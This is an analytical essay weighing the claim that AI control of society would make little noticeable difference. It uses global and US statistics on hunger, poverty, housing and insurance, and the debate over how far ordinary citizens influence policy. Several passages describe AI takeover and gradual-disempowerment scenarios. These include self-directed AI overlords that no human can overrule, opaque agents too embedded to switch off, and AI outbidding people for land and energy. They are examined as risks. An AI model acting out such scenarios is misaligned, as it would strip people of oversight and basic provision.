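# Would people notice if AI systems controlled society under the present political and economic system?

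## The claim, the reply and what would count as a noticeable change

Many people warn about artificial intelligence (AI) rule, meaning a society in which AI systems largely determine who gets what. Some expect a sudden takeover, while others expect decisions to shift gradually to software. One reply to all these warnings, called here the no-difference claim, is that a change of ruler would make little difference to most lives, because governments and companies already leave many people hungry, homeless or without a doctor, and already ignore much of what ordinary people want.

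People can reject the claim without believing in a robot coup. The deployment reply is that a welfare department or health insurer that hands its decisions to an AI system can change who receives money, housing or treatment on a large scale, while every minister and director stays in post. The department or insurer is the deploying organisation, which puts the system to use and sets its task.

Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as how badly institutions treat people now and what effects their use of software has had. Some of it arises because "nobody would notice" can mean either that people's lives would stay much as they are, or that their lives would change but nobody would trace the change to AI. Someone can be right about one of these claims and badly wrong about the other.

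### The argument in premises

A full written statement of the no-difference claim is hard to find, but people voice parts of it. In early 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed AI researchers about long-term risks. Eleven of the conversations appear in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*. Gates also asked an unnamed computational neuroscientist to picture the world in fifty years. The answer, in *Interview with cvgig* (2022), was "the same news with a different veneer", with better technology, self-driving cars, and people about as kind or cruel to one another as before. When Gates raised the idea of an AI chief executive, the neuroscientist saw little benefit. In the neuroscientist's view, corporations and governments around the world already abuse people, and the problem is their purpose, which greater efficiency would not fix.

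That comes close to the no-difference claim without quite reaching it. The neuroscientist put general AI at least fifty years away, which makes calm easier, and agreed with Gates that a powerful system with a badly specified goal would be dangerous. So the complete argument is a reconstruction. It runs like this:

1. The present system, today's mix of elected or authoritarian governments, markets and large corporations, leaves many people without basic provision, which means reliable access to food, clean water, housing and essential health care.
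2. Ordinary people do not steer that system.
3. AI systems in charge would be no more indifferent to ordinary people than today's rulers are.

Therefore most people would see little change under AI rule.

The argument moves from many people in premise 1 to most people in the conclusion. If a tenth of a population lacks basic provision, the other nine tenths have something that a new ruler could take away. The misery of that tenth gives the rest no reason to expect their own lives to stay the same. Whether the conclusion holds for them depends on how the new ruler would behave.

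Some of the people most worried about AI accept much of premise 2. David Duvenaud, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Toronto, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people's control over their own governments is already weak in many respects. He nonetheless warns of gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in work, government and culture. The two views are consistent, because people with little say over their government may still get food and medicine for other reasons, for instance because the government needs them healthy and at work.

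The best support for premise 3 is the record of companies, which already resist oversight much as people fear an AI would. O'Reilly's *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* gives the example of Purdue Pharma's lobbying over warnings for the painkiller OxyContin. But the premise only compares attitudes, so to reach a conclusion about results, the argument must also assume that equally indifferent rulers produce roughly equal outcomes. This assumption usually goes unstated, and it can fail. A landlord who cares nothing for the tenants still repairs the boiler if empty flats would lose him money, while an equally indifferent landlord who can fill the flats regardless leaves it broken.

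### The deployment reply

The deployment reply objects to premise 3 and the assumption hidden beneath it, but grants the rest. If the same people run things tomorrow with the same attitudes, but now have cheap software that can read every claim and watch every worker, their indifference affects more people. The neuroscientist who expected the same news with a different veneer made this point too, listing the use of AI to "kill or harm or disenfranchise large numbers of people in an automated way" among its risks. Both remarks can be true, because human character may stay the same while the tools for acting on it improve.

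Duvenaud gave a sharper version in *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022). Governments and social movements are already dangerous enough to ruin civilisation for good, Duvenaud said, and "the only thing that saves us is that these governments are incompetent". In this account, they eventually break down, and some people flourish in the disorder. Duvenaud cited North Korea as a regime that has lasted without AI, and expected AI to make control easier. These are one researcher's informal remarks, and a historian might well dispute how much incompetence explains. Still, they show what the no-difference claim leaves out. If people survive bad rulers partly because those rulers are incompetent, then a tool that makes them more competent matters a great deal, even if their motives stay the same.

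The reply does not depend on tyrants, either. Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI can do grave political damage with no malign actor and no malfunction, because it "only needs to amplify existing trends". His example, borrowed from the political theorist Langdon Winner, is the mechanical tomato harvester that engineers at the University of California, Davis, developed in the 1950s. It worked so well that growers without one could not compete, but only those with plenty of capital could afford it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs were lost.

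The harvester had no authority over anyone, so it is a good illustration of how a tool can redistribute income without changing who governs, but it is little guide to how large AI's effect would be. Butterick also has a stake in the matter, as co-counsel for plaintiffs in several cases against AI companies.

The web essay *The Alignment Problem* tries to explain why automation would make existing organisations harder on people. It lists three restraints on corporations: staff who object or stall, dependence on customers and a stable society, and slowness. None of these restrains an automated trading program, which has no colleagues to refuse an order, can profit from chaos, and can destroy billions in value within minutes. But the trading program is an unusually clear case. A supermarket that automates its pricing still has to find shoppers, and a hospital chain still has to find patients.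 Some organisations would lose these restraints long before others, so how much a person was affected would depend on which organisations they dealt with.

### Two kinds of AI overlord

The phrase "AI overlord" covers two different arrangements. A self-directed overlord is an AI system, or a population of them, that pursues its own aims and that no human can overrule. An owner-directed overlord carries out the aims of the company, party or person that owns it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Do alignment concerns extend to powerful non-AI agents* suggested that people who say they fear the self-directed kind mostly fear exploitation by owners. In the commenter's view, they worry that somebody will find a better use for the atoms they are made of, and a billionaire could do that as well as a machine. The commenter didn't think any of this was new, but thought that very strong AI "would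 amplify all of these problems immensely".

With an owner-directed overlord, premise 3 is close to true by definition, at least as a statement about attitudes, because the aims belong to the same sort of people who set aims now. But the overlord changes how much those people can do and how much they need anyone else, so the deployment reply applies most directly to this case.

Another doubt is whether a self-directed overlord's attitudes would resemble a human ruler's at all. In a talk about the interviews, Gates (2022) described a group of researchers who answered worries about AI by pointing out that humans have alignment problems too. (Alignment is the task of making a system's goals match what people want.) Gates said the two cases differ because most humans have far less power than a very general AI would, people build AI systems and so have a chance to shape their goals, and humans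 share a biology and much of their culture, while the range of possible AI values is far wider.

These points are not equally useful against the no-difference claim. The claim compares AI with rulers, who already have power over millions, so it hardly helps to observe that most humans don't. The chance to shape an AI's goals makes a better ruler possible as well as a worse one. The point about similarity is by far the strongest. Gates compared a self-directed AI to a person who steps on ants, without hatred, because they are in the way. Few human rulers are indifferent in quite that sense, since even a cruel one has relatives, needs soldiers and cooks, and breathes the same air as everyone else.

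The two arrangements can also be hard to tell apart. Duvenaud described to Gates a future in which AI agents make most of society's decisions in an opaque way, nobody knows whether to trust them, and switching them off would wreck the economy. Those agents would formally have owners, but the owners could not tell whether their own aims were being pursued or something else's.

### Control, and two senses of "noticeable"

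In this dispute, "control" has to mean the power to determine outcomes, regardless of who formally holds authority. For example, a minister who signs every recommendation a computer makes has formal authority but very little control.

Even with that definition, "losing control" is unclear. Ben Garfinkel argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that humanity has never controlled its own future. Nobody decided that farming should replace hunting and gathering, or that states, slavery and epidemic disease should follow. As long as groups compete hard, no generation really gets to choose what comes next. Garfinkel therefore asks separately whether the outcome will be worse and whether people will have less freedom to choose it. He adds that both worries remain even if AI systems do roughly what their users intend.

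Garfinkel's example is the film *The Matrix*, whose human characters live in a simulation run by machines. They may have almost as much influence over the long-run future as hunter-gatherers had, but they have far less influence over their own lives. Premise 2 is much more plausible as a claim about the long run than about daily life. A tenant with no influence on housing policy can often still move to another flat, and AI rule could take away that option without changing anything premise 2 describes.

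"Noticeable" needs the same care. A change is noticeable in one sense if people's lives measurably change, and in another if people recognise AI as the cause. Either can happen without the other, which gives four combinations:

| | People recognise AI as the cause | People do not recognise AI as the cause |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcomes change** | A benefits office cuts off thousands of families, and reporters trace the cuts to its software | Rents rise across a city, and tenants blame the economy |
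| **Outcomes stay the same** | A government announces that AI now writes the budget, and the budget looks like last year's | Officials quietly hand their decisions to software that decides as they did |

The no-difference claim is a prediction that the world will end up in the bottom row. Evidence that people failed to notice AI's role cannot confirm it, because people also fail to notice AI's role in the case of the rising rents.

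Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, gave 80,000 Hours an example in which outcomes change but people don't recognise the cause. Most people are better off, and a survey of living standards would show a large improvement. Nobody has a job, and candidates for office compete to offer the best state handouts. Voters go along with this because they are getting rich. Behind the scenes, a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone reads and believes.

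### A town of 1,000 households

A hypothetical town illustrates the distinctions. It has 1,000 households, and 100 of them lack basic provision under the present system. AI systems then come to control the town, and some years later somebody counts again how many households lack basic provision.

Suppose the count is still 100. The no-difference claim looks right, and may be, but the 100 could be different households. If the new system dropped 80 households that used to get help and added 80 others, 160 households would be living very different lives and the town's statistics would not show it. The claim is true only if the same people are treated roughly as they were before.

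Suppose instead that the count rises to 150. Fifty families notice at once that they cannot pay for food or rent. Whether they notice AI's part in this depends on whether the refusal letter mentions it and whether anybody can explain the refusal. The other 950 households see no change. Official figures might also miss the rise, because a random survey of 100 households would find about 10 in need before and about 15 after, give or take three or four each time, so chance could easily mask the difference. The claim that most people would notice no difference is literally true here, since 95 per cent of the town has seen little change, but it offers little reassurance when deprivation has gone up by half.

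At 600, five hundred households have lost what they had and only half the town is in the same position as before, so the claim fails. Everybody notices the outcome, because those who still have enough live beside people who don't, but they may not recognise the cause. Some residents would blame the mayor and some a recession. Under an owner-directed overlord, those who blamed the owners would be at least partly right, but might never learn how the owners had done it.

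The count could also fall to 10. As worded, premise 3 is that AI would be *no more* indifferent than present rulers, so it could be less indifferent. The conclusion that little would change requires AI to be about equally indifferent, which means ruling out a great improvement as firmly as a disaster. That is hard to justify. Gates thought that well-aligned AI could help to cure cancer. Duvenaud, though pessimistic about governments, thought that many people live in misery for reasons that society could fix within fifty years.

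Ninety households would feel the relief, but the 900 that always had enough might feel nothing, and the mayor would probably take the credit. Nobody could tell from a count of 10 who was in control. Butterick assumes that AI will broadly improve material well-being in the near term and still expects it to corrode democracy. The residents of a town like that would be better fed than ever, but if the system or its owners later changed course, the number of households without enough could rise from 10 to 600, and the residents would have no means of stopping it.

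## How well the present system provides food, housing and health care

Premise 1 is true. Hundreds of millions of people go hungry, and tens of millions have no health insurance in the United States, one of the world's richest countries. But the no-difference claim is about most people, so it matters how large the failure is and whether it is growing. Official figures give a fair idea of both, though each leaves some people out.

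### Hunger, poverty and water worldwide

Five United Nations agencies publish a joint estimate of hunger each year. UN News' *Global hunger declines again but progress remains uneven across regions* (2026) gives their latest estimate of about 645 million hungry people in 2025, or 7.8 per cent of humanity, down from 8.6 per cent in 2022. "Hunger" here means a lasting shortage of calories. Statisticians model the number from data on food supplies and on how unequally people eat. The presenter at a United Nations briefing gave a range of 608 to 696 million. That range is about twice as wide as the fall since 2022, but the improvement is probably real because the estimate has dropped three years running.

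Someone can get enough calories from maize porridge and still eat badly. According to UNICEF's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026), nearly one person in three cannot afford a healthy diet. Moderate or severe food insecurity includes skipping meals or settling for worse food because money is short. IISD (2026), a sustainable-development research institute, reports that it affected 25.8 per cent of the world's people in 2025 and more than half of people in Africa.

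Extreme poverty means living on less than $3 a day, adjusted for local prices. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) puts 811 million people below that line, about one in ten. According to the World Bank's *Poverty*, the number was around 2.3 billion in 1990, which was more than 40 per cent of a much smaller world population. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, estimates about 60 per cent for 1950 but warns that the early figures rest on few surveys and strong assumptions about how growth reached the poor.

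The long fall in the global rate of extreme poverty has stopped, and the rate is the same as in 2019. The World Bank calculates that 243 million fewer people would be poor today if poverty had kept falling as fast as it did from 2000 to 2013. More than half of the extremely poor now live in countries where extreme poverty rose over the past decade. If countries stay on their current paths, Mahler projects a global rate of about 15 per cent by 2050.

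The World Bank also changes the poverty line. In June 2025 it raised the line from $2.15 to $3 a day, which, as Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) explains, added 125 million people to the count without the world getting any poorer. A poverty line set in money is also a weak guide to whether people have a clinic within walking distance.

Water looks worse than poverty, partly because the standard is higher. UNICEF's *Fast facts* (2025) reports that 2.1 billion people, one in four, lack "safely managed" drinking water, meaning clean water at home whenever they need it. That count includes families with a decent well down the road as well as the 106 million people who drink untreated surface water. JMP's *Progress on household drinking water, sanitation and hygiene 2000-2024* (2025) adds that 2.2 billion people gained safely managed water between 2000 and 2024, while the population grew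 from 6.2 to 8.2 billion. This implies that about 2.3 billion people lacked it in 2000, so the number without it fell only slightly, even though their share of the population fell from more than a third to a quarter.

### Housing, food and health insurance in the United States

The claim is stronger in the United States, where a shortage of national wealth cannot explain homelessness. Local teams count the people in shelters and on the streets on one night each January. They found 745,652 in 2025, or about 22 in every 10,000 Americans, according to USAFacts' *How many homeless people are in the US?* (2026). Gonzalez Rice and Calabro (2026), of the National Low Income Housing Coalition, note that the 2025 count was the first to fall from the previous year since 2016. The count fell by a further 6.3 per cent in January 2026, to just under 700,000, according to The Las Vegas Focal's *Federal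 Homelessness Count Falls 6.3% Nationwide, but Southern Nevada Sees 12% Rise* (2026).

In *Homelessness in the U.S. saw its largest drop*, Ludden (2026) reports that US homelessness had its largest drop in more than a decade, but it fell from a record high. The 2024 count was 18 per cent higher than the year before, according to the housing department, HUD (2024). The Trump administration credits the drop to border security and public order, while the National Alliance to End Homelessness credits front-line services and points out that chronic homelessness stayed flat. The count is taken on one night, so it leaves out people who lose a home and find another between counts, as well as families staying with relatives because they have no home of their own.

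The Department of Agriculture classed 13.5 per cent of American households as food insecure in 2023, up from 10.2 per cent in 2021. These households lacked the money, at some point in the year, to be sure of having enough to eat. The category includes everyone from those who worried about food or ate a poorer diet to those who went days without eating, so it is much broader than the UN's measure of hunger. In September 2025 the department announced that it would end the annual survey, which will make later changes harder to detect.

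The usual measure of health care provision is insurance coverage. Briones and Cohen (2026) report in *Health Insurance Coverage* that 29.8 million people, or 8.8 per cent, were uninsured at the time of government interviews between February and June 2026. The 2025 figure was 8.3 per cent, and the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. But the rate among adults under 65 rose from 10.9 per cent in 2023 to 12.6 per cent in 2026.

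The Census Bureau gets a lower number, 7.9 per cent for 2025, according to Insurance Business' *US uninsured rate holds at 7.9% for 2025* (2026). The Bureau counts as uninsured only people who had no cover all year, according to SHADAC (2025), a health-data centre, so a worker who went without for ten months isn't counted. The uninsured rate has fallen a lot over the longer run. The Washington Examiner's *Uninsured rate held steady in 2024 with 27 million lacking health coverage* puts it at 13 per cent in 2013, the year before the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces opened, and between 8 and 8.5 per cent since 2018. These surveys don't properly cover people without an address or show whether insurers pay when somebody falls ill.

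### Failure depends on policy as well as wealth

Canada and the United Kingdom have lower incomes per head than the United States, yet both have public health systems that cover nearly all their residents. Patients there can wait a long time for treatment, so wider coverage doesn't necessarily mean better care. But a country as rich as the United States doesn't have to leave one person in eleven uninsured.

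A similar contrast exists inside the United States. Most states have used federal money to extend Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, to more adults, and ten states have refused. The CDC's *U.S. Uninsured Rate Unchanged in 2025* (2026) gives an uninsured rate of 18.1 per cent among working-age adults in states that refused and 9.0 per cent in those that accepted. The two groups of states also differ in their job markets and populations, so the Medicaid extension can't explain the whole gap, but it very likely explains some of it.

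Homelessness among military veterans kept falling through 2024 while it rose for most other groups. Soucy and Hall (2025), in *7 Takeaways from 2024 Point-in-Time Count Data on Homelessness*, attribute the decline to coordinated spending on housing and services for veterans.

In the poorest countries, the trouble is often a government that barely functions. Mahler lists 43 countries that are not on course to bring extreme poverty down to 10 per cent by 2050, and all but ten suffer from conflict, poor economic management or serious corruption.

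People who claim that AI control would make no noticeable difference usually say that today's misery is avoidable and that those in charge don't care enough to avoid it. If they are right, outcomes depend heavily on who is in charge and what they decide. A different decision about Medicaid, for example, would insure millions of people. So the more of today's deprivation a critic blames on rulers, the less plausible it is that a change of ruler would make no difference. The claim would be more plausible if deprivation were about the same under every ruler.

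### Is the present system "fairly aligned"?

The same figures bear on a dispute among people who worry about AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out in detail the danger that Duvenaud, one of its co-authors, warns of. The first of its six core claims is that societal systems, such as governments and economies, are at present "fairly aligned", in the sense that they "broadly incentivize and produce outcomes that satisfy human preferences". A footnote qualifies this by adding that the systems don't satisfy people completely or in every instance, and that the paper takes no position on whether they are just. On this wording, AI threatens whatever alignment exists now.

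The paper offers little evidence for "fairly aligned", which is a much stronger claim than "aligned to some degree". Critics can object that many institutions were failing before AI arrived. They can point out that the fall in poverty had stalled and that homelessness reached a record in 2024. On schooling, they can cite an international test of adult skills, in which the share of American adults in the lowest literacy band rose from 19 per cent in 2017 to 28 per cent in 2023. If citizens can't follow what their institutions do, and the institutions have stopped responding anyway, nobody can correct the drift that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

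Kulveit and colleagues' argument would hold without the word "fairly", as long as present arrangements keep outcomes much better than they would otherwise be, even if those outcomes are disappointing. The critics' argument depends on society's ability to notice and repair its failures having already decayed. They may be partly right, but society retains some of that ability, since the uninsured rate fell by more than a third after 2013, once Congress had changed the law.

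If the critics are right that institutions are failing, AI becomes more dangerous, because a society that is bad at fixing problems is less likely to undo a mistake. Their objection therefore doesn't support the claim that AI rule would change little. To support that claim, someone would have to show that institutions now give people almost nothing they could lose.

Much of the confusion comes from using two different standards. The United States does badly on health insurance when what people have is compared with what their society could afford to give them. But compared with having nothing, even mediocre governments and markets provide an enormous amount. People who argue that AI control would make no noticeable difference treat evidence that the system provides less than it could as evidence that it provides almost nothing.

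### How much is left to lose

The size of the second gap follows from the official figures. The last column below gives the number of people who have the food, housing or health care in question for each person who doesn't. For American food insecurity, it counts households instead of people.

| Measure | Share who lack it | Number who have it for each one who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Enough calories, world, 2025 | 7.8% | 12 |
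| At least $3 a day, world, 2026 | 10% | 9 |
| Safely managed water, world, 2024 | 26% | 3 |
| Secure access to food, US households, 2023 | 13.5% | 6 |
| Health insurance, US, early 2026 | 8.8% | 10 |
| A home, US, January 2025 | 0.22% | 450 |

The last column also shows how well a new ruler would have to perform just to keep the totals where they are. Suppose an AI system takes over American health insurance and, through error or indifference, drops 2 per cent of the people who now have cover. The insured outnumber the uninsured by about ten to one, so the system would have to insure about 21 per cent of those now uninsured to stop their number from rising. The imbalance is even greater in housing, where homelessness would double if one housed American in 450 lost their home.

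This arithmetic measures exposure and isn't a prediction. An AI system might cut nobody off, and Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome, "relative disempowerment", in which people lose influence over the economy but stay prosperous.

A defender of the no-difference claim could object that $3 a day is a miserable standard and choose a higher one, but the people a higher standard adds have more to lose. The World Bank counts 3.7 billion people, nearly half of humanity, living on less than $8.30 a day. By that standard the present system fails almost as many people as it serves, which is close to the majority needed for a conclusion about "most people". But someone living on $6 a day usually has food and a roof, and could lose both. The World Bank describes most of these people as one shock away from falling back into poverty.

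The claim is much stronger for someone at the very bottom. A man who sleeps under a bridge, with no insurance and no income, has little reason to fear a new government and might sensibly hope for one. But few people are deprived in every way at once. Even if every homeless American were uninsured, about 39 in 40 uninsured people would still have somewhere to live. An uninsured woman with a broken hip can still go to a hospital emergency department, which must by law stabilise her whether or not she can pay. Many of the people in the January count have a shelter bed, which is much worse than a home but much better than sleeping outside in winter.

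Governments can withdraw partial services like these, and the US government is doing so now without AI. Fortune (2026) reports a Congressional Budget Office estimate that Medicaid changes passed in 2025 could leave 10 million more Americans uninsured over a decade. It also reports that the end of some insurance subsidies should cut enrolment in marketplace plans by around 5 million in 2026. The same 2025 law takes food assistance from many people, and CBPP's *Analyzing the Census Bureau's 2025 Poverty, Income, and Health Insurance Data* points out that the 2025 figures predate most of the law's cuts. Many of those affected were already poor, and a critic of the present system would have listed them among its failures, but they still had benefits to lose.

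Outside the rich countries, people often have less state support to lose. The UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* reports that 3.8 billion people had no social protection benefit of any kind in 2023. They live by farming, trading and working, so they depend on land and prices. In the worst case that Kulveit and colleagues consider, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford even necessities. This could ruin a farmer who has never received state support, without any change in government policy.

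## How much ordinary citizens steer government now

Premise 2, that ordinary people do not steer the present system, is too strong. Its best-known support is an American study that found the average citizen has almost no influence on government policy. Critics have since shown that the study's data can't support such a strong conclusion, although they haven't shown that everyone has equal influence. Much of the dispute is about responsiveness, or how closely policy follows what citizens want.

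### What Gilens and Page found

For *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a proposed policy change. In every survey, Gilens fitted a curve relating support to income and used it to estimate support at the 50th income percentile, representing average citizens, and the 90th, representing the "economic elite". The researchers also recorded the positions of 43 prominent interest groups and checked whether the government made the change within four years. It did so in 588 cases, about a third.

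Gilens and Page then ran a regression, which estimates how much each factor matters when the others stay the same. Each group's preferences predicted policy on their own, but when Gilens and Page put all three groups into one equation, the effect of average citizens' preferences almost vanished (main results reprinted in Bashir's 2015 review of the study).

| Whose preferences | Estimated effect alone | Estimated effect with the other two held fixed |
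|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

A higher number means the chance of a change rises more steeply with a group's support. The 0.03 is too small to distinguish from zero. Gilens and Page also found that business groups had substantial influence, while unions and other mass-membership groups had little or none.

Bashir points out that even this equation accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in whether American policy proposals succeeded. Changes that neither income group favoured still happened 23 per cent of the time.

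The "elite" in the study is also not very rich. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) puts the 90th percentile at a family income of just over $155,000 in 2022, which two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together. Gilens and Page suspected that much of the influence they had detected belonged to multimillionaires and billionaires, but their data do not measure what those people want.

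### Middle-income and affluent Americans mostly agree

The two income groups usually wanted the same things. Their levels of support had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match, and differed by no more than ten percentage points on 82 per cent of the questions. A politician who listened only to the affluent would therefore have given the middle-income group most of what it wanted.

When most middle-income Americans favoured a proposal and most affluent Americans opposed it, or the reverse, the middle got its way in 47 per cent of cases and the affluent in 53 per cent, according to a count by Bashir cited in Enns's *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015). Branham, Soroka and Wlezien also found that the rich won more often than the middle, but by a margin small enough to be due to chance. The poor did slightly worse than either group, mostly because the middle and the rich could block proposals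 the poor wanted.

The 47 per cent figure probably overstates the influence of middle-income Americans. When they disagreed with the affluent, they were more often the side opposing change, and about two-thirds of all proposals fail. If proposals passed at the usual rate no matter who wanted them, a group that mostly opposed change would win more than half its disagreements without having any influence. Middle-income Americans won slightly less than half, which suggests that the affluent had an advantage.

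Gilens replied to Enns that affluent Americans were twice as likely as middle-income Americans to see the policies they strongly favoured adopted. Enns answered that this comparison uses only 5.1 per cent of the data, and that giving the middle the same success rate would have changed about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004. But 20 outcomes can matter a lot. A count of policies gives raising the minimum wage, one of Gilens's examples of a disagreement, no more weight than a minor change to procedure.

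When at least 80 per cent of middle-income Americans favoured a policy change, it happened 47 per cent of the time, according to Bashir. For affluent Americans, the figure was 52 per cent. Both groups often fail to get what they want because the American system makes change hard.

### Why the data cannot say who has influence

The groups agree so often that researchers have few cases they can use to separate one group's influence from another's. Bashir tested Gilens and Page's method on simulated data in which average citizens had more than half as much influence as the affluent. In more than 20 per cent of trials, the method wrongly estimated average citizens' influence at about zero.

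Gilens replied in 2016 that the simulation was flawed. Bashir had simulated about 50,000 datasets and kept only about 5 per cent of them, and in those the link between average citizens' wishes and policy was unusually weak. When Gilens removed this filter and another step that had shrunk the effects, the false result appeared less than 1 per cent of the time. His reply is convincing, so the simulation should be given little weight.

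Enns's 2026 objection is harder to answer. It concerns a separate analysis, in which Gilens kept only the proposals on which rich and poor differed by more than ten percentage points. Among those, support from the affluent predicted whether a proposal passed, while support from the poor (the 10th income percentile) did not. This seems a sensible way to find out who wins, but it can mislead. Four hypothetical policies illustrate how:

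| Policy | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| D | 70% | 50% | 30% |

The affluent like policies A and B more than the poor do, and the poor like C and D more than the affluent do. Within each pair, the policy with more support from the poor has a better chance of adoption. But if a researcher pools all four policies, the average chance of adoption is 30 per cent whether 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the poor are in favour, so the poor seem to have no influence. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each group disappears when the groups are combined.

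This doesn't prove that the poor have influence, because two different kinds of government could produce exactly the four numbers in the table. One responds only to the affluent, and a policy's chance of adoption is five points plus half their support. The other gives both groups equal weight, so the chance is half their average support, but any policy that the affluent like more than the poor do gets a ten-point bonus for some other reason.

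Enns found the same ambiguity in simulations based on Gilens's data. A simulated government that gave rich and poor equal weight, with a bonus for policies the affluent liked more, produced almost exactly the results that Gilens had read as evidence that the poor were powerless. But once Enns corrected for Simpson's paradox, a simulated government that ignored the poor appeared to respond to them. He concludes that the data cannot show which income group the government follows when it makes policy.

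Enns also thinks the main regression doesn't settle the matter. It relies on a correction for survey errors that affect both income groups at once, and the results change with the assumed size of those errors. Enns thinks Gilens and Page almost certainly assumed they were too large. He also notes that analyses limited to issues on which groups disagree would imply that women, Democrats and independents have no influence on American policy either, which is hard to believe.

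The bonus is real in the American data, since a proposal is more likely to pass when the affluent like it more than the poor do. The statistician Andrew Gelman raised this with Enns in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires ..."?* (2026) and asked whether the political conclusion had changed much. Enns replied that politicians lack the data to track the gap between rich and poor opinion, so something else must explain the bonus. His article suggests interest groups, the very rich or politicians' own opinions. He also doubted that the bonus was an advantage for the affluent. In 1986, for example, 17 per cent of the affluent and 6 per cent of the poor supported a cut to Medicare, the public health programme for older Americans. By the usual pattern, this gap made the cut more likely to pass, even though most of the affluent opposed it.

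The result still looks like a tilt towards people with money, as Gelman says, but Enns is right that having less influence has very different implications from having none. The evidence doesn't justify telling most voters that their political effort is pointless, as it would be if governments completely ignored them.

Enns found that the opinion of the public as a whole predicted policy at least as strongly as the positions of business groups did, which is evidence against rule by business lobbies alone. But the public's views had a correlation of 0.95 with those of the affluent, so we can infer little from this about the influence of middle-income or poor citizens.

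Some better evidence comes from California, where residents vote directly on many proposals. Brunner, Ross and Washington, whose work Enns cites, compared state legislators' votes on 77 proposals with the votes of the poorest and wealthiest neighbourhoods. They did not find that people with lower incomes were less well represented. The study covers only one state, where voters can bypass the legislature, but it uses real votes instead of poll answers.

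All this research may overstate how much influence ordinary people have, because it covers only proposals that somebody put on a ballot or in a survey. If powerful people keep an idea off the agenda, it never appears in the data as a defeat. Enns accepts that this could be happening and that it cannot be tested with Gilens's data.

### Other democracies

Governments outside the United States also seem to respond more to richer citizens. Wouter Schakel in the Netherlands and Ruben Mathisen in Norway used Gilens's approach and also found that policy followed the affluent much more closely than people on lower incomes. Private money plays a far smaller part in Dutch and Norwegian elections than in American ones, so if these results are right, campaign finance can't be the whole explanation for the American pattern.

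But Enns lists both studies among those that restrict the analysis to disagreements. His tests used American data, so the European findings might hold up under the same check or might shrink considerably. He also cites research, including work by Elkjær and Iversen on rich democracies, that finds policy sometimes follows middle-income or even low-income citizens more closely. It would be surprising if any large democracy gave all its citizens equal influence, but nobody yet has a reliable estimate of how unequal that influence is in Europe.

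### Coincidence and influence

People can get the policies they want without having any influence over them. Gilens (2015) stresses this distinction in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*. He says that he and Page never claimed that average citizens always lose, and that ordinary people often win, but as "coincident beneficiaries rather than causes of the victory".

Suppose a landowner maintains the only road to a village because his carts use it. The villagers have a good road and no complaints. If he starts sending his grain by rail, he stops repairing the road, and the villagers discover that they never had any say in the matter. If they had controlled the road budget, his change of plan would have made much less difference. But while he was still using the carts, nobody could have told from the state of the road whether he or the villagers controlled its upkeep.

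Poor and affluent Americans sometimes want the same health policy. In 1999, 94 per cent of the poor and 84 per cent of the affluent wanted to put $600 billion of the budget surplus into Medicare. Affluent people also grow old and have elderly parents. As long as they do, their preferences give poor pensioners some protection, even if no politician cares what those pensioners think.

So premise 2 can work against the no-difference claim, because the less influence people have, the more they could lose if their rulers' interests change. If ordinary people had no influence, everything they now get from government would depend on powerful people happening to want it too. An AI system that pursued its own aims would have no elderly parents who need hospitals, and an AI owner who no longer needed other people's cooperation might have little reason to fund hospitals for them.

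### The powers people still have

Ordinary people probably have little influence over particular policies, and less than richer people do. They also have some blunter powers that a study of individual policies can easily miss.

The most important way ordinary citizens steer government is by voting it out. People on low and middle incomes are a majority of the electorate, and changing the party in power can change a lot. Between 1999 and 2002, strong Democrats and strong Republicans differed by more than ten percentage points on 72 per cent of survey questions, while middle-income and affluent Americans differed that much on only 18 per cent of the questions in Gilens's data. Money doesn't always decide the result. Gelman cites the recent election for mayor of New York, which Andrew Cuomo lost despite his rich supporters. But voting is a crude way to steer policy, because someone who votes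 out a government over rents also gets the new government's policies on everything else.

Courts can help people who would lose any vote. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that officials must offer welfare recipients, who were poor and politically weak, a hearing before cutting off their benefits. But lawsuits are slow and expensive, and a person has to know what the government did before challenging it.

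People can also strike, protest or refuse to pay taxes. Mass protests and non-payment helped force the British government to abandon the poll tax, a flat-rate local tax, in the early 1990s. These methods work largely because employers need workers and governments need revenue.

Enns repeats an argument by the political scientists Bhatti and Erikson that politicians can safely ignore a majority only if its members don't realise they are being ignored, or don't care enough to act. Elections, lawsuits and protests are less useful when people cannot tell who made a decision or why.

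## Whether corporations and states already rule like machines

Some writers think that corporations, markets and government departments have run on their own logic for two centuries or more, and that no human being, rich or poor, is really in charge. This view is the strongest theoretical support for the no-difference claim. If inhuman systems already determine who gets food, housing and medicine, AI rule would only replace one such system with another.

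### Corporations as slow AI

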